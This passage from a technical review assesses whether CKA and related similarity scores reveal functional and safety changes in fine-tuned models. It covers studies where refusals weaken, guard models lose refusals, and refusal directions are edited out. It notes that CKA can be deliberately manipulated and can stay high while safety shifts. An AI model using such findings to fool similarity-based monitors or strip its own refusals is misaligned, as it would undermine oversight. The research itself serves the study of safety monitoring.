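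For the sensitivity test, they deleted a layer's principal directions, starting with the weakest. At each stage they measured how accurately a linear probe classified sentences from SST-2, a collection of film reviews, as positive or negative. They counted a change in an index's score as detectable once it exceeded the average gap between BERTs that had started from different random weights. The table shows how far the deletion had gone in the last layer when each index crossed that threshold. Probe accuracy was 80% before any deletion, and guessing would give 50%.

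| Index | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

After about 745 of its 768 directions had been removed, the layer was still more similar to the original, as measured by CKA, than an independently trained BERT was. By then the probe's accuracy had fallen from 30 percentage points above chance to 13.

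The threshold is lenient for fine-tuning, where much smaller departures from 1 matter and a researcher might notice the damage earlier. The ranking of the three indices is probably more informative than the exact percentages.

PWCCA was the most sensitive index but the least specific. Ding and colleagues compared the layers of one BERT with each other and with the layers of a BERT trained from a different random seed, and averaged the results over five pairs of networks. Under PWCCA, layer 7 was less similar to layer 7 of the other network than to any other layer in its own network. CKA did much better. Under CKA, the two seventh layers were more similar than layers 7 and 4, or 7 and 10, of the same network. Procrustes distinguished layers only when they were four or five apart. PWCCA's low specificity matters less when comparing a parent model with its descendant, because both started from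 the same weights.

### How well the scores rank functional differences

Ding and colleagues then replaced the detection threshold with a correlation. They collected a set of representations, measured a function such as probe accuracy for each, and took the most accurate one as the reference. For every other representation, they calculated its difference in accuracy from the reference and its dissimilarity to the reference under the index. The rank correlation between these two measures is 1 if both put the representations in the same order.

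One of these benchmarks extended the deletion test to ten BERTs with different random seeds. The researchers applied 14 levels of deletion to each model, from none to 767 of the 768 directions, which gave 140 versions of a layer. They repeated this for layers 8 to 12. The table lists this benchmark and the others for language models.

| What varied | Function measured | Linear CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA |
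|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed and layer depth | Probe accuracy on SST-2 | 0.905 | 0.890 | 0.829 |
| Random seed and layer depth | Probe accuracy on QNLI | 0.876 | 0.862 | 0.763 |
| Random seed and deleted directions | Probe accuracy on SST-2 | 0.751 | 0.860 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on part of HANS | 0.462 | 0.551 | 0.568 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.227 | 0.243 | 0.204 |
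| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.122 | 0.071 | 0.031 |

CKA was the best index for differences between layers and the worst for deleted directions. Its correlation of 0.751 in the deletion benchmark may overstate its sensitivity, because a rank correlation depends only on order. An index whose scores fell from 1.0000 to 0.9999 in the right order would achieve a perfect correlation, even though the scores would be identical when rounded to two decimals.

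The HANS benchmark is the closest to ordinary fine-tuning. It used 100 copies of one pretrained BERT, each fine-tuned with a different random seed to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies performed similarly on ordinary test sentences. The sentences in each HANS pair share many words, which can mislead a model into concluding that one follows from the other. On the pairs where that conclusion is wrong, accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. Ding and colleagues calculated the similarity scores only on ordinary sentences, and all three indices still correlated with HANS accuracy, so activations on ordinary inputs can carry some evidence about behaviour on unusual ones.

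That evidence was weak in the harder benchmarks, where both the pretraining and the fine-tuning seeds varied. For numerical reasoning, the correlations at most layers were indistinguishable from zero. A similar test with 100 image classifiers and 19 kinds of image corruption gave average correlations of 0.041 for CKA and 0.060 for Procrustes. Ding and colleagues suggested that accuracy may have varied too little in these benchmarks for the indices to detect. If so, an index may detect large behavioural differences but miss moderate ones.

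Later tests, which Klabunde and colleagues review in their survey, did not identify a single best index. Hayne and others deleted units from image classifiers and found that CKA and Procrustes tracked the functional damage better than the CCA family did, whereas PWCCA had been the best index in the BERT deletion benchmark. A later benchmark, ReSi, compared more than 20 measures on vision, language and graph models. It correlated each measure with differences in accuracy, how often two models' predictions disagreed, and differences in their predicted probabilities. No measure was consistently best, and even the one with the best average rank for predicted probabilities ranged from 1st to 18th, depending on the model and dataset. The results for Procrustes depended strongly on whether the researchers rescaled the activations first.

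### Deleting the strongest directions

Raju (2026), in *Geometric Stability*, ran the deletion test in the opposite order, removing the strongest directions first. The activations were artificial, and their *i*-th singular value was 100/*i*. Linear CKA between the original activations and what remained fell to 0.273 after one deletion, 0.136 after two and 0.043 after five.

The deletion formula predicts this. The variances are proportional to 1/*i*², so their squares are proportional to 1/*i*⁴, and the sum of 1/*i*⁴ over many directions is about 1.0823. Deleting the first direction then gives

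CKA = √(1 − 1/1.0823) = 0.276

For two deletions the same calculation gives 0.135. The formula also shows what would happen if someone deleted the weak directions of this layer instead:

| Directions that remain | Linear CKA | Procrustes similarity |
|---|---|---|
| All except the first | 0.276 | 0.626 |
| Only the first | 0.961 | 0.780 |
| Only the first two | 0.991 | 0.872 |
| Only the first ten | 0.9999 | 0.971 |

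CKA weights directions by their squared variance, so deleting a single direction can reduce the score to 0.276, while deleting hundreds can leave it at 0.991. Neither score shows whether the deletion damaged the model's function.

Raju reports a Procrustes score of 0.389 after the first deletion, compared with 0.626 in the table. The square of 0.626 is 0.392, so Raju appears to have used a squared version of the index. A researcher who missed this would conclude that the damage was much greater in one case.

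In another experiment, Raju added random noise to the 478 weakest of a layer's 512 directions and left the other 34, which accounted for 90% of the variance, unchanged. With a little noise, CKA stayed above 0.999, but with enough noise it approached zero. Deleting a direction removes only the variance it already has, whereas noise can add any amount. CKA can therefore fall sharply when weak directions change, if the change makes them strong. A fine-tuned model that develops a large new pattern of activity is easier to detect with CKA than one that loses a faint pattern.

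### Erasing a concept

Concept erasure removes one kind of information from a network's activations while trying to preserve the rest. In *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, Pont and Garth (2026) compared CKA with task performance after such edits. They took activations from frozen image and text models, reduced them to 128 dimensions and applied seven existing erasure methods. They then trained new linear classifiers on the edited activations.

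Besides overall accuracy, they measured worst-group accuracy. They sorted the test examples into four groups, one for each combination of task label and concept label, and reported the lowest of the four accuracies. In the Waterbirds dataset, the task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds, and the concept to erase is whether the background shows land or water. The bird appears on its usual background in 95% of the training images, but in the test images each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. In Jigsaw, a dataset of online comments, the task is to detect toxic comments, and the concept is whether a comment mentions gender or sexual orientation.

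The table shows the results for four of the methods, INLP, LEACE, RLACE and LEOPARD.

| Dataset | Linear CKA with the original | Worst-group accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.85 to 0.86 | fell from 56.5% to 13.7–27.9% | fell from 89.0% to 85.2–85.7% |
| Jigsaw | about 0.99 | 53.3% before, 52.6–55.6% after | fell from 71.6% to 65.8–67.6% |

On Waterbirds, erasing the background made the classifier nearly useless for one group, although CKA was still about 0.85 and overall accuracy dropped by less than four percentage points. The two smaller groups each make up 11% of the test images, so even complete failure on one has a limited effect on overall accuracy. CKA also averages over inputs, so a small group has little effect on it.

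Pont and Garth present Jigsaw as a second example of high similarity alongside poor worst-group accuracy, but that accuracy was already 53.3% before the edit, so the erasure did little or no harm to the worst group. Jigsaw is better evidence that CKA can stay high when an edit removes most of a concept's linear signal. Before erasure, a linear probe could detect the concept with a score of 41.6, where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The erasure methods reduced this to below 10, removing more than three quarters of the information a linear readout could use, yet CKA stayed at about 0.99. A small neural network could still recover much of the concept from the edited activations, scoring 31 to 36 compared with 43 originally.

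The same data also show the opposite error. On Jigsaw, the erasure method Obliviator left activations with a CKA of 0.17 and LEACE left them with a CKA of 0.99, yet worst-group accuracy was 52.6% with both. Overall accuracy differed only slightly, at 64.4% with Obliviator and 67.6% with LEACE. Pont and Garth's own method separates the concept from the task before erasing the concept. Combining it with LEACE, RLACE or LEOPARD lowered CKA on Jigsaw from 0.99 to about 0.9 but preserved the task better, raising worst-group accuracy from about 53% to 61%.

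### Large drops in CKA without a loss of function

Klabunde and colleagues describe how Davari and others deliberately produced a low score. They took two identical copies of a representation and moved a single input's activations in one copy. This reduced CKA almost to zero, although the classes were as easy to separate as before.

A short calculation shows how one input can have so much influence. Let X be the centred activations for *n* inputs, and let Y be the same except that one input has moved a distance *t* along a direction in which no input varied before. Let **c** be a list with 1 − 1/*n* for the moved input and −1/*n* for each of the others. After centring,

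YYᵀ = XXᵀ + *t*²**cc**ᵀ

The second term grows with the square of the distance and eventually becomes much larger than the first. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and variances of 100, 10, 5, 2 and 1, moving a typical input by 317 units reduces CKA to 0.71, and moving it by 1,003 units reduces CKA to 0.10. If the readout gives no weight to the new direction, none of the outputs change.

Ordinary fine-tuning seems unlikely to move a single prompt by 317 units, which is about 32 standard deviations along the strongest direction. A more realistic problem is a prompt that is an outlier both before and after training. It dominates both Gram matrices and keeps CKA near 1, whatever happens to the other prompts. A few hidden units with very large values can have a similar effect, and Klabunde and colleagues note that language models such as BERT often have them. Rescaling every hidden unit to the same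 variance reduces their influence, but it also changes which differences the index ignores.

Davari and others also adjusted the activations of several layers until the CKA scores between them matched values chosen in advance, while barely changing the network's function. Csiszárik and others reported similar results. A developer could therefore manipulate CKA scores before presenting them to someone else as evidence. Klabunde and colleagues raise this concern for legal disputes over whether one company reused another's model.

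Low scores can also arise without manipulation. According to *Contravariance Theory*, raw CKA is sensitive to differences irrelevant to the task, such as duplicated units and unequal scaling. For example, suppose two networks compute the same two uncorrelated signals of equal variance, but one has *m* copies of the first signal and one of the second, while the other has one copy of the first and *m* of the second. Their CKA is 2*m*/(*m*² + 1), which is 0.198 for ten copies and 0.02 for a hundred. Each network's readout can compensate by dividing the weights for each signal by its number of copies. Brief fine-tuning is unlikely to create such a difference between a model and its parent, so this explanation applies mainly to separately trained networks.

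Raju found a milder version of the effect in ordinary training, comparing image classifiers trained by the standard method with others trained by sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours solutions that tolerate small changes to the weights. Raju varied the strength of this preference and repeated each setting with 15 random seeds. On CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, average accuracy stayed between 77.0% and 78.1% at every strength, but CKA with the standard model fell to 0.772 at the weakest setting and 0.765 at the strongest. On the ten classes of CIFAR-10, accuracy stayed between 94.9% and 95.6%, while CKA fell to 0.925. A CKA of 0.77 therefore need not indicate a worse model, although stable average accuracy does not rule out changes on particular inputs.

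### Scores inflated by small samples

CKA also depends on the number of inputs. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, studied this problem because recordings of brain activity often have far more measurements than images. They use an approximation for the score between two random matrices that have nothing in common. If both have *P* units and *N* inputs, it simplifies to

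CKA ≈ P / (P + N + 1)

The next table applies this to layers with 4,096 units.

| Number of inputs | Expected CKA between unrelated random matrices |
|---|---|
| 200 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 |
| 4,096 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.29 |
| 100,000 | 0.04 |

The diagonal of the Gram matrix causes this inflation. Each diagonal entry is the dot product of an input's activations with themselves, which is always positive and grows with the number of units. The random activations of two unrelated inputs are nearly orthogonal, so the off-diagonal entries are comparatively small. With many units and few inputs, both Gram matrices are roughly multiples of the identity matrix, so the angle between them is small.

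The inflation narrows the range of scores for a fine-tuned model. With 200 prompts and 4,096 evenly active units, replacing a layer's activations with unrelated noise would still leave a CKA of about 0.95, so any lesser damage would have to score between 0.95 and 1.

Real layers rarely have such evenly spread activity. If the variances along the principal directions are v₁, v₂ and so on, the same calculation applies with *P* replaced by an effective number of directions:

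P_eff = (Σᵢ vᵢ)² / Σᵢ vᵢ²

The participation ratio equals the number of units when all the variances are equal, but it is only 1.4 for a layer with variances of 100, 10, 5, 2 and 1. Two unrelated layers of that kind would have an expected CKA of about 0.007 with 200 inputs. Concentrated variance reduces small-sample inflation, but it also makes CKA insensitive to the weaker directions. Evenly spread variance makes CKA more sensitive to those directions but more inflated in small samples. Sample size probably doesn't explain the high scores in the concept-erasure experiments, because Pont and Garth used 128 dimensions and several thousand test examples.

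Murphy and colleagues recommend an existing correction, debiased CKA, which Kornblith and colleagues had added to an updated version of their paper. It sets the diagonals of both Gram matrices to zero and corrects for the effect of centring. Let K and H be the two matrices without their diagonals, and let **1** be a list of *N* ones. Each product of Gram matrices in the CKA formula then becomes

S(K, H) = [tr(KH) + (**1**ᵀK**1**)(**1**ᵀH**1**) / ((N − 1)(N − 2)) − 2(**1**ᵀKH**1**) / (N − 2)] / (N(N − 3))

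where tr(KH) is the sum of the diagonal entries of KH. Debiased CKA is S(K, H) divided by √(S(K, K) S(H, H)). It can be negative, and for unrelated representations it is close to zero.

To test the correction, Murphy and colleagues compared a random matrix of 1,024 inputs and 1,024 units with other random matrices with between 10 and 250,000 units. Ordinary CKA rose steadily with the number of units, while debiased CKA stayed near zero. They then compared two image classifiers with brain recordings from people looking at the same pictures. As a control, they shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched the pictures. For magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields, ordinary CKA was as high with the shuffled recordings as with the correctly ordered ones, and debiased CKA was about zero in both cases. For functional magnetic resonance imaging, debiased CKA was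 slightly positive in the correct order and zero after shuffling.

The shuffling test is just as easy to run on a fine-tuned model. Shuffling the rows of one activation matrix gives the score the two models would get if their responses to individual prompts were unrelated. This score is a more meaningful baseline than zero.

Debiasing leaves the weight of each direction unchanged. In Raju's deletion test, removing the strongest direction reduced ordinary CKA to 0.273 and debiased CKA to 0.262. Some bias also remains after debiasing. *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) proves that neither CKA nor the squared Procrustes distance has an unbiased estimator. Debiased CKA divides one unbiased estimate by the square root of the product of two others, and this division introduces a new bias.

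They instead study a distance that avoids the division, the centered kernel distance:

CKD² = S(K, K) + S(H, H) − 2S(K, H)

When researchers can record only some of a network's units, comparing a unit with itself adds a further upward bias to the first two terms, and Xiong and colleagues correct for that as well. They prove that the variance of the resulting estimate is at most proportional to

CKD² · ε + ε², where ε = 1/M + 1/N_X + 1/N_Y

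Here M is the number of inputs, and N_X and N_Y are the numbers of units recorded from the two networks. The rate does not depend on how complex the inputs are, so estimates for photographs need not require far more data than estimates for simple patterns. The bound also tightens as the networks become more alike.

This seems promising for comparing a model with its own descendant, but the theory assumes that researchers sample the units of the two networks independently. In a fine-tuned model, they can record every unit, and each one corresponds to a unit in the parent. Xiong and colleagues also warn that bootstrapping, the usual way to estimate uncertainty by resampling the data, is unreliable when the distance is close to zero. Most comparisons of a model before and after light fine-tuning would fall in that range.

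The choice of inputs can inflate scores even in large samples. Klabunde and colleagues describe work by Cui and others, who found that two untrained networks with random weights could have a higher CKA than two networks trained for the same task. Inputs that resemble each other tend to produce similar activations in the early layers of almost any network, so some of the measured similarity comes from the inputs. Cui and others proposed using regression to remove this part before comparing networks.

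### From deliberate edits to fine-tuning

Researchers who edit a model deliberately know exactly what changed, unlike those who observe a fine-tuned model. If an edit removes a function and CKA stays near 1, then a high CKA score does not guarantee that a function survived. One example is enough to show this, and the deletion and erasure experiments provide several.

The controlled tests provide much less evidence about how often fine-tuning causes such a change. Ding and colleagues removed hundreds of directions in order of variance, but gradient descent has no built-in tendency to remove them in that order. Fine-tuning changes the weights to reduce a loss, so it may strengthen directions, rotate them, create new ones or do several of these at once. Some of these changes would be easier to detect with CKA than the removal of weak directions.

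The tests also differ from fine-tuning in how they measure function. Ding and colleagues, like Pont and Garth, trained new classifiers (probes) on the altered activations, whereas a fine-tuned model relies on its own later layers. If those layers do not adapt, the model may lose more function than the probe's accuracy indicates. It may also lose less, because later layers can use nonlinear information that a linear probe misses.

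The HANS benchmark avoids both problems because it used models that had actually been fine-tuned and measured their own answers. However, it compared sibling models with each other, not with their common parent. It also used the most accurate model on HANS as the reference, and identifying that model required running the behavioural test first. Even with this reference, CKA's rank correlation with the difference in behaviour was 0.462.

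Ding and colleagues suggested extending their approach to models with backdoors, which are built in to make a model misclassify certain inputs. These models are closer to the case that matters for safety, because ordinary training produces the internal change and the researcher still knows which behaviour to test.

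## Similarity scores in models whose safety behaviour changed

Three studies from 2026 went beyond deliberate edits and measured both CKA and safety behaviour in the same fine-tuned models.

### Reasoning training that weakened refusals

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, used low-rank training to fine-tune two chat models, the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct. The training data consisted of 10,000 worked answers to questions in mathematics, code and general reasoning. It contained nothing harmful, but every answer included a long thinking trace before the final reply. To measure safety, they gave each model the 300 harmful requests in the HEx-PHI benchmark. Another language model graded the visible replies from 1 to 5, and a grade of 3 or more counted as fulfilling the request.

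The harmfulness rate rose from 10.0% to 20.3% in the 3B model (from 30 to 61 of the 300 requests fulfilled) and from 13.3% to 25.3% in the 7B model (from 40 to 76). Repeated grading of the same replies changed the rate by at most 1.3 percentage points, so grading noise doesn't explain the increase. Zhu and colleagues' figures show that the 3B model still withheld harmful help in about four cases out of five, although they write in their introduction that refusals fell from over 90% to the level of chance.

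They compared every layer before and after training, using the activations at the last token of each prompt. They calculated linear CKA on the 300 harmful requests and, separately, on 300 harmless instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset of instructions and answers. To find layers where harmful requests were affected most, they divided one distance from perfect similarity by the other:

ratio = (1 − CKA on harmful prompts) / (1 − CKA on harmless prompts)

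A ratio of 2 means CKA fell twice as far on harmful prompts as on harmless ones. The table shows selected layers, numbered from 0.

| Model | Layer | CKA on harmful prompts | CKA on harmless prompts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 0 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.76 |
| 3B | 6 | 0.976 | 0.989 | 2.21 |
| 3B | 11 | 0.966 | 0.972 | 1.20 |
| 3B | 20 | 0.920 | 0.957 | 1.88 |
| 3B | 23 | 0.819 | 0.920 | 2.27 |
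| 3B | 30 | 0.593 | 0.668 | 1.22 |
| 3B | 35 (last) | 0.459 | 0.472 | 1.02 |
| 7B | 8 | 0.962 | 0.966 | 1.13 |
| 7B | 17 | 0.780 | 0.853 | 1.50 |
| 7B | 24 | 0.737 | 0.623 | 0.70 |
| 7B | 27 (last) | 0.674 | 0.576 | 0.77 |

In the 3B model, CKA on harmful prompts is above 0.96 in the first twelve layers and above 0.9 in the first 22 of 36, so a developer who sampled only those layers could have concluded that little had changed. Checking every layer would have revealed a large change, but most of it was not specific to safety, since CKA at the last layer is almost as low on harmless prompts (0.472) as on harmful ones (0.459). In the 7B model, the last layers changed less on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, although the harmfulness rate had nearly doubled.

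The ratio is more informative than either score alone. It peaks between layers 20 and 26 in the 3B model and between layers 15 and 19 in the 7B model, and Zhu and colleagues identify these as the layers that encode the decision to refuse. The ratio is also high in early layers, reaching 2.21 at layer 6 of the 3B model. Zhu and colleagues dismiss those values as noise because both distances are tiny (0.024 and 0.011 at layer 6). That is plausible, but they give no margin of error for CKA, and a CKA score slightly below 1 can accompany a decisive change.

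The study also published CKA profiles only for the two models that became more harmful, so it lacks a comparison with models that stayed safe. Zhu and colleagues trained several other models on data from the same source, and none of them became more harmful. The harmfulness rate fell from 12.7% to 5.0% in Gemma 3 4B, and from 7.0% to 6.3% in one run of Qwen2.5 14B and 4.7% in another. CKA profiles for these models could show whether the drop in late layers and the peak in the ratio also appear when a model keeps refusing harmful requests.

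### What the activations still revealed

Zhu and colleagues used two linear probes to investigate why refusals had weakened. The first sorted all 600 prompts into harmful and harmless, and in both models its accuracy was 98% before training and 98% or slightly higher afterwards. The second used only the harmful prompts and predicted whether the model would refuse or comply. Before training, its predictions from some of the middle and late layers were more accurate than always guessing "refuse", but after training this was not true at any layer. They conclude that the models could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones but no longer acted on that information.

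The evidence for the first half of this conclusion is fairly good, although the harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets, so a probe could partly rely on differences in style. The evidence for the second half is weaker because refusals far outnumbered compliant answers. The original 3B model refused about 274 of the 300 requests, so always guessing "refuse" would be right about 91% of the time. At the layer where the probe first beat this baseline, its accuracy was 92.3% compared with 91.7%, a difference of about two prompts. A score that weighted refusals and compliant answers equally would be a better test. The 14B model offers some support for Zhu and colleagues, because it kept its refusals after training and the same probe reached 97% on it, against a baseline of 93.3%.

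Another possible explanation for the probe's failure is that the outcome often depends on what the model writes in its thinking trace, so the activations at the end of the prompt may not determine it yet. Neither original model ever produced a trace, but after training, traces appeared in 46% of the 3B model's replies to harmful requests and 60% of the 7B model's. Of the replies with a trace, 41.7% and 39.2% respectively were harmful, compared with 1.9% and 4.2% of those without. In two thirds of the harmful replies with a trace, the model explicitly mentioned safety or ethics in the trace but complied anyway. If the outcome does depend on the trace, CKA at the last prompt token measures the model before the outcome is decided.

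Zhu and colleagues also measured movement along a single direction. They took 520 harmful requests, paired each with a standard refusal and with a compliant answer, and averaged the difference between the original model's activations for the two. Scaled to length 1, this average is the safety direction **s**. For a given prompt, the displacement is

d = (activations after training − activations before) · **s**

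A negative displacement means training moved the activations away from refusal. In the 7B model, the displacement was negative at all five layers of the peak and averaged −7.08. In the 3B model, it was positive at some layers and negative at others, and averaged almost exactly zero.

Among prompts whose harmfulness grade changed, displacement correlated with the change in grade (rank correlations of 0.475 in the 3B model and 0.277 in the 7B model). Zhu and colleagues interpret this as more harm where the activations moved further from refusal. If the change in grade is the new grade minus the old one, that interpretation requires a negative correlation. The positive values fit it only if the change is the old grade minus the new one, and Zhu and colleagues do not specify which they used.

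Their training experiment is more convincing. They repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty on the squared displacement in selected layers. Penalising the peak layers of the 7B model reduced the harmfulness rate from 25.3% to 11.3%, slightly below the original model's rate. In the 3B model, penalising the peak layers only lowered the rate from 20.3% to 18.7%, because the activations still moved in later layers. Extending the penalty to layers 19 to 32 brought the rate back to 10.0%. A single direction therefore had a strong influence on safety, and comparing CKA on two sets of prompts helped to locate it.

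### Guard models after ordinary fine-tuning

Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, argue most explicitly that CKA tracks safety. They studied three guard models, which screen requests before they reach another AI system. They fine-tuned each on 2,000 harmless examples from Alpaca, once normally and once with a penalty on changes along the directions that best separate harmful from harmless prompts. They calculated CKA with the original model at the last layer and counted refusals on 20 harmful prompts.

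| Guard model | Fine-tuning | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | ordinary | 85% | 0% | 0.00 |
| Granite Guardian | with penalty | 85% | 75% | 0.98 |
| LlamaGuard | ordinary | 5% | 15% | 0.83 |
| LlamaGuard | with penalty | 5% | 25% | 0.83 |
| WildGuard | ordinary | 35% | 5% | 0.83 |
| WildGuard | with penalty | 35% | 20% | 0.86 |

Hossain and colleagues draw their main evidence from Granite Guardian. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced both its CKA and its refusals to zero. With the penalty, CKA was 0.98 and most refusals survived, even though drift, the average distance that activations moved within the separating directions, only fell from 48.6 to 30.4. WildGuard had the lowest drift of the three models after ordinary fine-tuning, at 17.2, but still lost most of its refusals. They conclude that the arrangement of prompts relative to each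 other predicts safety better than the distance that activations move. But drift depends on the scale of a model's activations, so we can learn little from comparing it between models.

The other two models do not support a close link between CKA and refusals. CKA was 0.83 both when WildGuard's refusal rate fell from 35% to 5% and when LlamaGuard's rose from 5% to 15%. The penalty raised LlamaGuard's refusal rate by another ten percentage points without changing its CKA. The study also measured the distance between the average harmful and harmless activations, divided by the spread within each group. In WildGuard, this measure rose from 0.97 to 1.01 as refusals fell.

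Hossain and colleagues also tested WildGuard on four standard benchmarks of harmful requests, with LlamaGuard as the judge. The attack success rate was 9.2% for the original model, 17.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and 3.6% after fine-tuning with the penalty. The two fine-tuned versions had similar CKA scores of 0.83 and 0.86, although attacks succeeded nearly five times as often on the version without the penalty. Training that improves safety also changes activations, so you can't tell from a drop in CKA whether safety has improved or worsened.

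The figures for Granite Guardian after ordinary fine-tuning may come from a failed run. CKA, the average cosine similarity with the original activations, the class separation and the distance between the class averages are all exactly 0.00, and none of the 20 answers was a refusal or harmful. The zero scores would result if the fine-tuned model's activations were all recorded as zeros. The drift of 48.6 is also consistent with this, since it would then equal the size of the original activations in the separating directions. Hossain and colleagues interpret the zeros as a complete collapse of the model's internal distinction between harmful and harmless prompts. If the run did fail, its results can't show whether CKA detects a realistic loss of safety.

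The measurements have other weaknesses. With 20 prompts, each answer counts for five percentage points, so LlamaGuard's apparent improvement comes from two prompts. Hossain and colleagues identified refusals by keywords, but guard models are classifiers that often respond with a label instead of an apology. This probably explains why 90% of the original LlamaGuard's answers counted as ambiguous.

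The CKA scores came from 64 inputs, taken from a set of 80 that contained only 38 different harmful prompts and 20 different harmless ones. So few inputs can inflate CKA, and without a shuffled baseline it is unclear how much similarity a value of 0.83 represents. The penalty also trained the models to keep their activations close to the originals on the same set of prompts, which directly explains part of Granite Guardian's recovery to 0.98.

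### A large gain in refusals at a CKA of 0.95

Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *One Modality to Forget Them All*, studied the opposite change, in which training makes a model refuse more. They trained vision-language models, which accept both images and text, on harmful requests in one medium and tested whether each model would also refuse harmful requests in the other. During training, they discouraged harmful answers, rewarded a fixed refusal and tried to preserve answers to harmless questions. After training a model on text, they tested it on pictures of written requests.

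They scored answers in two ways. A keyword method counted every answer without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack, and a judge model, LlamaGuard 4, checked for harmful content.

| Model | Trained on | Tested on | Attack success by keywords | Attack success by judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | text | images | 85.6% to 0.9% | 33.8% to 0.4% |
| InstructBLIP | text | images | 96.6% to 4.4% | 12.4% to 0.0% |
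| IDEFICS | text | images | 92.6% to 0.0% | 0.3% to 0.0% |
| LLaVA | images | text | 73.6% to 40.3% | 36.1% to 13.9% |
| InstructBLIP | images | text | 95.2% to 3.1% | 15.3% to 2.8% |
| IDEFICS | images | text | 100.0% to 31.9% | 31.9% to 9.7% |

Balaji and colleagues calculated debiased CKA between the original and trained models on 100 inputs of each type. CKA stayed near 1 through the early and middle layers and dropped sharply in the last ones, mostly on harmful inputs in the medium used for training. In five of the six settings, refusals transferred more strongly when CKA on the other medium was lower, as one would expect if CKA tracked behaviour. The exception was LLaVA after text training, where attack success on images fell from 86% to 1% but CKA on images was still 0.95. Balaji and colleagues do not say which layer the 0.95 comes from.

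LLaVA's score shows that refusal behaviour can change almost completely on one kind of input while CKA on that input remains high. The size of the behavioural change depends on the scoring method, since the judge found harmful content in only a third of the original model's answers. The judge also missed about half of the answers that human annotators considered unsafe. Both scoring methods still show a large reduction. The five settings that agree with CKA are weaker evidence than they appear. For IDEFICS, the judge found almost no harmful answers before text training, so the transfer there consists mainly of new refusal phrases.

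Balaji and colleagues suggest that the exception arises because LLaVA uses the same decision boundary near its output for text and images. Moving that boundary would change the response to both without reorganising the image representations. Another possible explanation is that training may have shifted all harmful images towards the same fixed refusal. Because they calculated CKA separately for each type of input, centring would have removed this shared shift. Zhu and colleagues' scores on harmful prompts would also miss a shift common to all the prompts.

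The new refusals were also fragile. When Balaji and colleagues tested the text-trained LLaVA on 90 images that presented harmful requests in more varied styles, 69.2% of its answers contained no refusal phrase, and the judge found 16.3% unsafe.

### How many direct cases there are

A clear, direct example would be a model that lost many of its refusals during fine-tuning while CKA stayed near 1 at every layer. No published example is known. This is weak evidence that such models are rare, because few studies measure both refusals and CKA, and an example may exist in work that uses other terms for them.

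Three results come close to showing that ordinary fine-tuning can remove refusals while CKA stays high. In Zhu and colleagues' 3B model, CKA was near 1 only in the early layers. Granite Guardian trained with the penalty had a CKA of 0.98 at the one layer measured, and its refusal rate was ten percentage points below the original's, a difference of two prompts. LLaVA's training added refusals, with a CKA of 0.95 between the original and trained versions on the relevant inputs. Because CKA is symmetric, the score would be the same if the training were reversed and the refusals removed. LLaVA therefore shows that two versions of one model can differ greatly in how often they refuse despite a high CKA, but not that ordinary fine-tuning removes refusals in this way.

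*Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) tracked representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates two tables of similarities between inputs, during the training of Qwen3-8B. RSA rose from 0.060 to 0.24 while the attack success rate fell from 24.2% to 15.1%. Late in training, RSA fell again and attack success rose, so the relationship was not just due to both changing steadily over time. However, RSA here measures agreement with a reference pattern, whereas a before-and-after CKA score compares a model's activations with its earlier ones. The result suggests that similarity to a well-chosen target can track safety closely, but it does not show that before-and-after CKA can.

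*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) examined two models whose weights had been edited to remove the refusal direction. It compared the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts in each model before and after the edit. In the Llama model, the average cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.45, but in the Gemma model it was 0.84 and never fell below 0.70 in the layers tested. Even a measure aimed directly at refusals can therefore give very different scores for the same kind of edit.

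*Skin-Deep* (2026) compared chat models from different families and found that their CKA scores were well above a shuffled baseline, although the models separated harmful from harmless prompts most strongly at different depths. None of these models was a fine-tuned version of another, so the result is only indirect evidence about fine-tuning.

### Why a small update can undo refusals

We can therefore only infer whether ordinary fine-tuning could remove refusals and leave CKA near 1, mainly from research into how models stop refusing. That research suggests that refusals depend on a small part of a model's computation, and that brief training on harmless data can disrupt it.

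One reason is that refusals depend heavily on the first few words. A language model writes one token at a time, each based on the text so far, so an answer that begins with an apology will usually continue as a refusal. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) measured the probability that an answer would open with a refusal in five models. Fine-tuning on harmful data lowered it from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07. It also turned the directions that represented harmfulness by an average of 54.4 degrees. This was a substantial internal change, but it could still have little effect on CKA if those directions accounted for little of the variance.

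Harmless data can have a similar effect. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B extra safety training until neither fulfilled any HEx-PHI request. They then fully fine-tuned the models on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples, in 25 weight updates. The attack success rate rose from 0% to between 59.6% and 85.7%, depending on the model and the amount of safety training. Starting each answer with "I'm sorry" lowered the rate from 85.7% to 34.9% in one version of the Llama model and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another, with no further training. Ten safety examples restored refusals completely.

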